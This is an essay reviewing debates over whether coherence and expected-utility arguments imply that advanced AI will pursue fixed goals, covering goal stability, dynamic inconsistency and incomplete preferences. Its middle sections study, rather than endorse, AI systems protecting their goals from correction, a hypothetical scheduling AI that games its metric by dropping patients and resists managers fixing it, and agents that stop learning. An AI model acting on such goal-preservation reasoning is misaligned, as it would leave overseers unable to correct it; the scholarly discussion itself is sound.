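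In the first example, each department may spend its own budget perfectly even though a different split between them would save more lives. In his talk, Omohundro said that inconsistency in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. This is close to what Christiano means by internal coherence. A measurable goal helps here, as it helped the campaign with two offices, because the hospital can compare what each department pays to save a life.

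### Any behaviour can count as coherent

The academic who paid the dean three cents might insist that nothing went wrong. Perhaps they wanted to hold C, then B, then A again, and thought the experience was worth three cents. Describing the outcomes in more detail removes the inconsistency, as it does for the Allais chooser.

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), showed that a description of this kind is always available. Shah, an AI safety researcher, considers an agent's whole policy, which specifies what it would do after any possible history of the world. For a history h and an action a, let

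U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no policy can score more. It therefore maximises U, whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards each twitch as it happens. An agent that always chooses the action beginning with the letter A also maximises some utility function, as does one that follows a list of random actions. Nobody can exploit these agents in any particular way, and it is hard to see what it would mean to exploit a robot that doesn't seem to want anything.

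This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which mostly concerns choices between lotteries. An observer who knows exactly what follows from each action sees no lotteries, and the axioms then require little more than transitivity. The observer can satisfy transitivity by ranking the history the agent chose above the others. The theorem can constrain behaviour more if the outcomes are states of the world at a single time, because the ranking then can't depend on how the agent got there. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI would care only about such states, and those states leave out some of what people care about.

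Intelligence doesn't guarantee goals either. Shah imagines an agent that predicts the future very accurately but doesn't use its predictions when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about AI developers and doesn't follow from coherence. He rejects the inference that a superintelligent system must be coherent and must therefore pursue goals in the dangerous way many people fear. He leaves open whether people would build goal-directed AI for other reasons. He also expects a system with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed in most cases, because a function someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

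If Shah is right, coherence alone can't explain why some optimisers outcompete others, because the twitching robot is perfectly coherent and would still lose any competition for resources.

### What changes if the agent has goals

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, accepted Shah's central argument but didn't think it refuted Yudkowsky. Kosoy took Yudkowsky to mean that if an agent has goals, expected-utility maximisation is the right way to model how it pursues them, not that every intelligent system has goals. The original arguments fit this reading. Omohundro defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world, as Shah points out, and Yudkowsky's administrator wants to save lives from the start. Shah agrees that the reasoning works for an agent that cares about reasonably simple things, but he objects when people leave that assumption out.

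Kosoy also conceded that the conclusion remains empty without some limit on what a utility function can reward. An obvious limit is to count only outcomes. If all that matters is which contract the academic ends up with and how much money they have, trading through C and B is worth nothing and the three cents are wasted. Yudkowsky already applies this limit in his examples, where he assumes that people want more fruit and don't care how they get it.

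The restriction needs a justification for each kind of agent. It suits a firm whose owners look only at the annual accounts. It also suits an AI whose training rewarded only results, because cycling between options would have taken effort and earned nothing. It does not suit a holidaymaker who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, an example from Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Bales concludes that we can learn something about future AI from expected-utility theory only if we already know a good deal about what such systems will prefer. The original argument was appealing because it seemed not to need that knowledge.

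Another proposal, from *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a 2019 reply to Shah, is that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as pursuing a goal. A short program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the twitching robot perfectly. A program that modelled the whole world and worked out which twitch maximised Shah's function would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program's moves, however, are easier to predict by asking which would help it win than by working through its code by hand. Shah answered that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. The test separates the robot from the chess program, but we have to know how a system behaves before we can use the test to say whether it has goals.

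Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, answers Shah differently. She agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. An observer can always invent preferences that make an agent's behaviour look coherent, but the agent's real preferences may still conflict, which gives it a reason to change. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

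Her more realistic example is Assistant-Bot, an imaginary program that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes the upgrade was for. Perhaps the program simply likes agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have both a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, then the program, its makers and its users all have a reason to correct the inconsistency.

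Grace expects such corrections to make agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen. It is more likely to settle on a figure such as twelve than to develop a taste for one exact sequence of red and blue balls. It will then want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. An agent that always values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't contradicting itself, so it faces no such pressure to change, though its owner might still want to change it.

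It isn't always clear what an agent's real preferences are. If we infer them only from its behaviour, Shah's construction applies again. Grace admits that she has no exact definition, though the problem seems less serious for organisations, where one can ask each department what it wants. She also doubts that an incoherent agent must want to reform, and Bales gives a reason why it might not. If the academic breaks the circle by deciding that A is better than C, they will then pay to swap C for A, a job that is worse by their old preferences.

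No one knows how strong the pressure is, either. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't stopped people from making Allais's choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only that the pressure is above zero for systems that are already somewhat goal-directed.

### How much the waste costs

These replies leave a conditional claim. If an agent cares about outcomes that take scarce resources to achieve, and its choices imply conflicting rates of exchange between those outcomes, it can end up with less than it could have had. Shah's objection that coherence can't supply goals doesn't apply here, because the claim is about agents that already have goals. How much less the agent ends up with depends on how often something in its surroundings turns the inconsistency into a loss.

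Someone whose circular preferences cost three cents per round of trades loses about $11 a year at one round a day. If a trading program exploits the same preferences 1,000 times an hour, the loss is about $263,000 a year. If nobody offers the trades, there is no loss. Circular preferences can also waste resources without an opponent. In Omohundro's example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis drives round in circles, wasting time and energy that nobody else gains.

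Omohundro thought that advanced AI would remove its own weaknesses, even those that nobody had yet exploited. In his view, markets and evolution act only on mistakes that competitors are already exploiting. But a system that can examine and rewrite itself could look for every possible vulnerability and remove it, provided that this didn't take too many resources.

Bales thinks that removing inconsistent preferences will often not be worth it. Protection against hypothetical exploitation is worth nothing, and real exploitation requires somebody who knows about the inconsistent preferences, wants to take advantage of them and can offer the right trades. That person could often use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market instead, all of which also work on perfectly coherent agents. An AI developer might therefore do better to teach a system about finance than to remove the last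 inconsistencies from its preferences.

The hospital loses lives even without an opponent, but it still has to weigh the cost of finding its mistake. A $200,000 audit uses money that could have saved ten people through infection control. At the original prices, the audit is worth paying for only if it leads the hospital to move more than $250,000 between departments. If the two departments were already paying $48,000 and $52,000 for each life saved, moving $100,000 would save only about 0.16 of a life, and the hospital would do better to skip the audit.

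## The case that a goal should stay fixed over time

A hospital that spends the same amount per life saved in every department can still waste money if its aims keep changing. Suppose one director most wants to save children and starts building a children's wing. The next cares most about the elderly, so she has the half-built wing demolished to make room for a hip clinic. Each director's preferences may be consistent, but the hospital has paid to build and demolish a wing that never treated a patient.

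AI Impacts gives the example of a company that cycles through three chief executives who disagree about everything. One week the company tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its main business. The executives waste a lot of effort even if they don't sabotage each other, because each spends time removing what the last one introduced.

A company whose goal may change also loses out in its dealings with outsiders, even in weeks when the goal stays the same. A dye works won't expand for a customer that may leave textiles before the new vats arrive, and a good textile designer will want more pay to join a company that may soon close her department.

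Changes of goal do the most harm to long projects. Suppose a company has a project that takes ten months and is worth nothing until it is finished, and the company abandons it whenever the company's goal changes. If the goal survives each month with probability 0.95, independently of the other months, the company finishes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. If the monthly probability is 0.80, the company finishes with probability 0.11. For a two-month project the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.64, a much smaller difference. If the company starts a new ten-month project after every change of goal, it will take 13 months on average to finish one when the monthly probability is 0.95, and 42 months when it is 0.80. An agent with unstable goals would therefore do well to avoid long projects.

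### Plans that the planner won't follow

Agents can also undo their own plans when nobody has replaced them and they have learned nothing new. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed how this happens to someone who has to spread a fixed stock of goods over a period of time. At date τ, the person chooses the plan C that maximises

∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt,

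where u is the satisfaction from consuming C(t) at date t. The discount function λ gives the weight of that satisfaction when it lies t − τ in the future. Because the weight depends on how far off a date is, it changes as the date approaches.

Suppose someone values a reward d days away at 1/(1 + d) of its amount, and can have £100 on day 10 or £120 on day 11. On day 0, the £100 is worth 100/11, or about £9.09, to them and the £120 is worth 120/12, or £10, so they plan to wait. On day 10, the £100 is worth £100 and the £120 is worth only 120/2, or £60, so they take the £100.

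A bank could profit from this by running a money pump. The person would pay it 50p on day 0 to lock in the £120, then £20 on day 10 to break the lock. They would end up paying £20.50 for £100 that they could have had for nothing.

Strotz proved that people with preferences of this form are sure to keep to their original plans only if they discount at a constant rate, so that λ(d) = kᵈ for some constant k. Each day then counts for k times as much as the day before it, however far in the future the two days are. At k = 0.9, £120 tomorrow is always worth £108 today, and the person waits for it on day 10 just as they planned.

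People who foresee their own change of mind can bind themselves, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments a year instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up. When people can't bind themselves, he recommends that they choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. In the example, the person would stop counting on the £120. Economists call such changes of mind dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) notes that they affect risk-taking as well as procrastination, since people plan which risks to accept tomorrow and then decide differently.

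Strotz did not consider the change of mind irrational, because on each day the person does what is best by that day's weights. He compared one person over time to an infinity of individuals, which makes it hard to say whose loss counts. Much of what an agent loses by changing its goal is a loss only by the standard of the old goal. The £20.50 is a waste by anyone's standards, but if the person simply takes the £100 on day 10, only their earlier self has reason to complain. Similarly, the hospital's second director regrets the demolition bill but not the hip clinic.

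### Why an agent would protect its goal

An agent considering a new goal still has its old goal, so it judges the change by the old one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. The AI would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its current goal would likely lead to more.

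Omohundro concluded in 2008 that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave the example of a robot whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible. He argued that the robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an agent's tendency to preserve its goals "goal-content integrity". He considers it more fundamental than self-preservation for software, which can easily copy itself or move to another machine. A copy with the same goal can carry on the work, but a program whose goal has changed may do nothing for the old one. Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals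 as it learns better ways to achieve its final goals.

The argument also assumes that the agent can foresee how it would behave with a different goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out what happens without this assumption in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, an agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move to give itself a utility function that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

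Suppose the program has ten games left, gets one point for each win, and has a 70% chance of winning each game. If it changes its utility function, it will stop caring about chess and lose them all. Its decision depends on how it values the future:

| Type of agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 7 | 10 |
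| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will play as before | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for how it will really play | 7 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it may ruin its own program by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of itself that it brings about will also act optimally by the original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already shown that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only when the result is strictly better, but the later proof doesn't need that condition.

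Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, since they define the agent as one that maximises its original utility, knowing fully what its modifications would do. The theorem identifies a design that would keep its goal, but doesn't show whether developers will build AI that way. With this design, the chess program could still tamper with the chessboard software so that it reports wins. The argument also depends on a capable agent having a definite final goal, which some researchers doubt.

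### When changing a goal pays

An agent can sometimes achieve more of its current goal by changing that goal. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward, so Alice expects it to break the promise and treats it badly. If the AI could visibly change its utility function to give breaking promises a large penalty, Alice could trust it, and the AI would do better even by its original goal.

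Omohundro gives cruder examples. A system that has become very poor might accept money to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would give up some of its goals to avoid being destroyed. The old goal still determines the choice in both cases, so the examples are consistent with the reasoning about paperclips and thumbtacks, but they show that this reasoning doesn't always favour keeping a goal.

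This matters if success is measured by control over resources. Miller and colleagues imagine many AI systems of similar power in fierce competition. Each can gain a slight advantage by giving up a little of its original goal to become a more trustworthy partner or a more convincing opponent. The survivors end up with almost the same utility function and retain hardly anything of their original goals. A system that refused to change its goal would have lost the competition.

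The case for changing goals is a game-theory argument illustrated with a fictional story, and its proponents expect little change in an AI that is far more powerful than everyone around it. Others must also see the new goal and believe that it will last. Alice, a character in the story, has no reason to trust an AI that can drop its love of honesty as easily as it acquired it. Even an agent that gains by changing its goal therefore needs some way to make the new one stable.

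### Bold and cautious agents

Computer scientists have tested a narrower kind of stability, the tendency to finish one plan before considering another. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by moving tiles into holes. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear while the agent is deciding what to do, so it can miss chances to score while it thinks.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold agents, which complete a plan before they reconsider it, with cautious ones, which reconsider constantly. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent too much time deliberating. The cautious agents could do better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed when a plan had become pointless.

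In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, the computer scientist Pollack extended the experiment to a more complicated Tileworld, where agents also had to buy fuel and earned more for matching a tile's shape to its hole. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times for 80,000 time steps. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

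The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change, though the difference was not enormous. The difference was statistically significant at every rate Pollack tested from 3 to 50 on her scale, most clearly at 20, but chance could explain it at 1, the slowest rate, and at 60.

Her explanation is that an agent in a slow world has plenty of time to think, so it gains little by thinking less. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so commitment becomes more valuable. At still higher speeds, an agent completes so few tasks that missing a good one is a serious loss. At a speed of 60, both agents failed at nearly everything.

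Commitment never hurt performance in Pollack's experiment, even at speeds where its value declined. This may be partly because her strategy let an agent interrupt a plan for an option that looked important enough. She also found that extra commitment made no difference beyond a certain point.

All these agents had the same final goal, scoring points, and kept it throughout. The experiments therefore support being somewhat stubborn about plans when thinking takes a lot of time, but they don't measure what an agent loses when its final goal changes. Testing that would require changing the agent's internal scoring rule every few hundred steps and counting the points it lost under the original rule.

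### Stubborn goals in people

People often stick to a goal when they would do better to switch. Psychologists usually treat this as a bias, but there may be good reasons for it, as Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in their 2025 review, *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*.

A familiar explanation is the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people carry on because of what they have already invested. One experiment in the review suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Adults and children chose between two goals and learned, either before or after choosing, what each goal would take to achieve. Those who chose first tended to keep their choice after learning this, although they had not yet invested anything in it.

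Holton and colleagues suggest three pressures that could make sticking to a goal useful. One is the effort that thinking takes. Someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne can ignore every other recipe for the rest of the day, and can ask a housemate to pick up the pasta. In an experiment by Holton and others, people worked towards a chosen goal while the value of that goal and its alternatives kept changing. They attended less and less to the alternatives, and the most committed people were the worst at reporting what they had seen of them. But they still responded when their own goal lost value. Checking one goal instead of all of them is a way to stay flexible with little effort.

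Temptation also puts pressure on a goal. The cook may want lasagne all day and then want a takeaway when passing the shop, much as Strotz's planner changes course when a reward is close. A goal that narrows attention could protect the earlier decision. In one study, people reminded of a goal such as studying were slower to recognise a word for a related temptation, such as "basketball". This is indirect evidence, because people who recognise the word more slowly may still give in to the temptation.

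The last pressure is the need for motivation when rewards are distant or abstract. People may take up football for their health or to see friends, but during a match they try to score. Nobody could choose each pass by working out its effect on their friendships. A concrete target gives them something to aim at from moment to moment, which is close to Christiano's idea that measurable goals bring stability. The danger is that players may carry on for the sake of winning after the game has stopped being good for their health or friendships.

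There is much stronger evidence that people are stubborn about goals than that this stubbornness benefits them. In laboratory tasks, overcommitment usually lowers people's scores. Holton and colleagues reply that such tasks leave out most of what makes commitment useful in ordinary life. This is plausible, but the studies they cite don't measure the benefit over a lifetime. Their review also includes a meta-analysis in which people who could let go of goals had less stress and better wellbeing, although the pattern reversed among people at risk of depression.

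People are often much more flexible about how they reach a goal than about the goal itself. If the usual shop has no lasagne sheets, a cook planning lasagne may drive across town before considering a curry. This resembles Bostrom's distinction between final goals and subgoals, but lasagne is only a means to a good dinner. A cook who cared only about dinner would buy curry ingredients whenever that was less trouble, without changing their final goal.

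### When a fixed goal does harm

An agent that protects its goal will protect a mistaken goal just as firmly. Suppose a hospital's managers want healthier patients but give their scheduling AI the goal of shortening the waiting list. The AI may shorten the list by removing people from it. If it is what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent, it will also resist when the managers try to correct its goal, because a corrected AI would leave the list longer.

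Keeping a goal fixed can also stop an agent from learning what to value. Some researchers have proposed AI systems whose utility functions change as they find out what people want. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent of this kind would prefer to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because its future self would otherwise pursue the wrong goal by the standard of its current utility function. Such an agent might also stop exploring, since trying actions that look second-best lowers expected utility in the meantime, even though it is often the only way to discover a mistaken belief.

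An agent can sometimes learn without changing its goal. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. It can settle the conjecture and change everything it does while keeping the same utility function. A hospital could also keep the goal of giving patients the care they would want while revising its view of what care that is. But someone still has to decide what counts as evidence of patients' wishes, and could get that wrong too.

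People's goals are less clearly defined, and Bostrom suggests that we often let our values drift because we don't know exactly what they are. Some people even choose to change their values, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Strotz thought that people don't commit themselves in advance more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. They will even pay to keep their options open.

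Drift alone is a poor remedy for a bad goal. Suppose the goal of a ten-month project has a 50% chance of being a mistake, which would make finishing the project worthless. An agent that never changes its goal completes a worthwhile project half the time. An agent whose goal has a 5% chance of changing each month, whether or not the goal is a mistake, does so only 30% of the time. But an agent that reviews its goal after a month, reliably detects any mistake and restarts with the right goal if necessary will always complete a worthwhile project within eleven months. A realistic agent would accept that review only if its original goal allowed for error.

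## The case that efficient agents need not maximise one utility function

The chess program that resists changes to its goal has a single utility function, but many agents do not. A graduate may be able to rank all the accounting jobs on offer, and separately all the orchestral ones, yet be unable to compare the best accounting job with the best orchestral one. No utility function can represent these preferences, because a utility function ranks every pair of options. The graduate may still lose nothing by leaving the comparison unresolved.

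In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley defends the possibility of efficient agents that don't maximise one utility function. He argues that no theorem shows that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they act like expected-utility maximisers. People often cite supposed "coherence theorems" of this kind to argue that sufficiently advanced AI will act like an expected-utility maximiser, since it won't pursue dominated strategies.

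### What the theorems prove

Thornley goes through the results that people usually cite:

| Theorem | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Savage | A similar result, in which the agent's preferences determine its probabilities as well as its utilities | Any mention of dominated strategies |
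| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another result of the same type, from different axioms | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book | Someone can sell an agent bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its probabilities break the rules of probability | Any limit on its preferences |
| Complete class | If preferences are complete and transitive, a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | Agents with incomplete preferences |

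The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument, since it concerns dominated policies. But it assumes that the agent can rank everything, which is the point in dispute. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would be enough if violating any of its axioms led to a loss. Money pumps are meant to show this, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences.

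One commenter objected that the cited results are obviously theorems about coherence, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't foolish. Thornley replied that, whatever the theorems are called, none of them shows that every agent who fails to maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He is right, but the challenge still needs an answer.

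### Gaps in a ranking

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent or may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone choosing between two pots of $10 is indifferent, so an extra dollar in either pot would make them prefer it. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the album's owner can't decide, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make them prefer it, which shows a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, since improving one of two equally valued options must break the tie.

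A single choice doesn't reveal whether a person values two options equally or has a gap in their preferences, because they might toss a coin in either case. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data for AI training generally have to pick one of the options, so the data can't record a gap. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite experimental evidence that people have incomplete preferences. One of their examples is a person who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

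### How remembering prevents a loss

The owner prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A−) but can't rank the album (B) against either. A dealer offers to swap A for B, and then B for A−. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, so a naive owner might accept both. Accepting both is a dominated strategy, because refusing both would have left the owner with the same egg and one more dollar.

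Unlike the academic with circular preferences, the owner of the egg doesn't want to make every swap, and can avoid the loss with a simple rule: never choose an option worse than one already turned down. Having given up A, the owner refuses A− and keeps the album.

Thornley shows that this rule never makes agents act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers and their own responses. Suppose an agent passed up X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y. The agent must take Z, which goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it also prefers X to Z, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

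Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because he holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. On this view, once the egg is gone, taking A− instead of B can't be a mistake, so the mistake must have been giving up the egg. From this he derives a second money pump, in which incomplete preferences force the agent into a loss. Thornley answers that the argument about AI needs a prediction about behaviour, and that an advanced system has an obvious reason to remember what it turned down.

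Still, the money pump is no reason to prefer remembering over ranking, since the owner could avoid the loss just as well by deciding that the egg is better than the album. But people who fill gaps in their preferences hastily may create a circle. If the owner decides on Monday that the egg is better than the album, and on Tuesday that the album is better than the egg plus a dollar, they will keep paying to trade in a circle, since they also prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

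### Petersen's choice rule

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this idea into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans still open to it and discards any that is worse than another of them, along with any that is exactly as good as a discarded one. It can then choose any remaining plan that wasn't worse than a plan available earlier.

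At the start, the owner of the egg can keep it, swap it for the album and stop, or make both swaps. Making both swaps would leave the owner with A−, which is worse than the egg, so the owner rules that out. After the first swap, the owner can either keep the album or take A−, and neither is worse than the other. But A− is worse than the egg the owner could have kept, so the owner keeps the album.

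The rule also stops agents from missing gains. Suppose the dealer offers the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. An agent that accepts only things it prefers to what it has will refuse the first swap and miss the dollar. Under Petersen's rule, keeping the egg is worse than making both swaps, so the agent gives up the egg. It can then keep the album or take the egg plus a dollar.

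Petersen proved that agents who follow the rule never choose a plan that is worse than another available plan. This also holds under uncertainty if the agents work backwards from what they would do later. Their preferences don't need to be transitive, as long as they never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

### Does the agent now act as if it had a full ranking?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Petersen's rule conceded too much. As he understood it, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. If so, the rule fills all the gaps in the agent's preferences at once. This matters to Thornley, who hopes to use such gaps to build AI systems that accept being shut down.

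Petersen replied that an observer can learn little about an agent's preferences from one choice. An agent offered the egg, the egg plus a dollar, or the album might take the album today and the egg plus a dollar tomorrow. If it were offered each pair of options many times, it would sometimes choose the album over the plain egg and sometimes the reverse, and likewise with the album and the egg plus a dollar. But it would always choose the egg plus a dollar over the plain egg. To fit these choices, a utility function would have to give the album the same value as the plain egg and the same value as the egg plus a dollar, even though the agent always prefers the latter.

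A single run of choices always fits some utility function, so Wentworth is right that an observer who sees only one run can't detect the gaps. But if the observer uses that run to predict what the agent will do when it starts afresh, the prediction may be wrong.

Gaps can close permanently when an agent meets an option it didn't foresee. Suppose the owner trades the egg for the album, expecting no more offers, and the dealer then offers A− for the album. The owner has to refuse, and will now act as though the album were better than A−, even though they couldn't rank the two before. Petersen proved that this effect is limited. If the graduate can compare accounting jobs with each other and orchestral posts with each other, but can't compare any accounting job with any orchestral post, then they can still choose freely between the best job of each kind, however many offers came before.

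That guarantee assumes that no salary, however large, would make an accounting job better than an orchestral post. It doesn't cover the many real gaps that a high enough salary would close.

Thornley admits another weakness, which is that the usual argument that agents will protect their goals gives them no reason to keep the gaps in their preferences. Someone who can't rank the egg and the album needn't resist a change that would make them prefer the egg, since choosing the egg is already acceptable to them.

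### Committees whose members have a veto

Wentworth had once defended incomplete preferences himself. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he imagines a two-member committee that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They will move from plain cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both together, but they will never swap one topping for the other.

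Nobody can take money from this committee by leading it through a cycle of trades, because it never returns to an option it has left. Yet no utility function describes its preferences. If it valued the two toppings equally, a tiny bonus would make it switch, and it doesn't. Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind, with enough utility-maximising members, can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. Nau had already proved a related result for choices under uncertainty in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006). When preferences are incomplete, they are represented by a set of probability and utility pairs rather than a single pair, as if the committee's members could differ in their beliefs as well as their desires.

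Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Each trader may maximise a utility function, and the market may be so efficient that nobody can reliably exploit it. But what the market as a whole will buy depends on which traders are rich, which depends on past trades. Two markets with identical prices can end up with different holdings. This is a fair answer to the commenter who wanted a capable system with incomplete preferences, although a market isn't an agent in the ordinary sense.

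By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind, persuaded by the alignment researcher Nate Soares. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that committee members can all gain by agreeing to complete their shared preferences. In its example, John and David value three of the possible toppings as follows:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
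| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether David and John start with mushroom or anchovy. If they get mushroom, a shop will offer to change it to anchovy, and if they get anchovy, the shop will offer pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they are equally likely to end up with mushroom or anchovy, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If they both agree before the toss to give up their vetoes, they are equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth an average of 2.5 to David and 2 to John.

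The agreement has to change if the chances are uneven. Suppose they start with anchovy three quarters of the time. Giving up both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he wouldn't agree. But suppose he gives up his veto only a third of the time, and John always gives up his. They still end up with anchovy three quarters of the time, and get pepperoni instead of mushroom the remaining quarter. David's average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

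Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a deal is possible whenever a committee prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. They also show that a committee with no such gaps already behaves like a utility maximiser. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the members will keep making deals until the gaps are gone. They ask economists why nobody is getting rich by arranging the missing deals if markets really have no single utility function.

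### Whether the deals are necessary

Thornley answered that the committee loses out because of how it votes, not because its preferences are incomplete. Its members consider one swap at a time and veto any they don't like. They could instead compare whole series of trades, reject a series only when another available one is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, and choose freely among the rest. Before the coin toss, David and John can see that refusing both swaps is worse for each of them than accepting both, so the new rule excludes refusing both. It doesn't give them a full ranking, and they can still choose a plan that favours David or one that favours John.

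This works only if they can see the better plan. Thornley argues that if they can't, they won't know they missed anything, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences. Pressure to change them would have to come from somebody who can see the better plan, such as a designer, or from a training process that penalises the losses. Wentworth and Lorell had allowed for this, and Thornley accepts that it could happen.

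Even a designer doesn't always gain by filling a gap. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between the egg and the album. Half the time, the album would have led to the egg plus a dollar, and half the time the egg would have led to the album plus a dollar. If the agent picks the egg with probability p, its chance of missing the better result is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the album is the route to the better egg 60% of the time, a designer can cut the chance of a miss to 0.4 by making the agent always choose the album. So the case for completing preferences depends on which opportunities are common.

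Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades are coming, and that small examples hide this. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain series of trades as a gamble. But the agent then needs a way to compare gambles, and people disagree about how it should do that with incomplete preferences.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the owner of the album will be able to swap it for the egg plus a dollar. One commenter argued that keeping the plain egg is then a mistake. Giving it up leads to the egg plus a dollar if the toss goes well and to the album otherwise, so the result is either better than the plain egg or unranked against it. Thornley showed that this principle leads in a circle:

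| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Album | Album |
| 2 | Album minus $1 | Egg plus $1 |
| 3 | Egg | Egg |
| 4 | Egg minus $1 | Album plus $1 |

On one side of the coin, each gamble's prize is a dollar better than the next gamble's, and on the other side the two prizes are unranked. By the commenter's principle, gamble 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. An agent that followed the principle would have circular preferences, which everyone agrees are wasteful.

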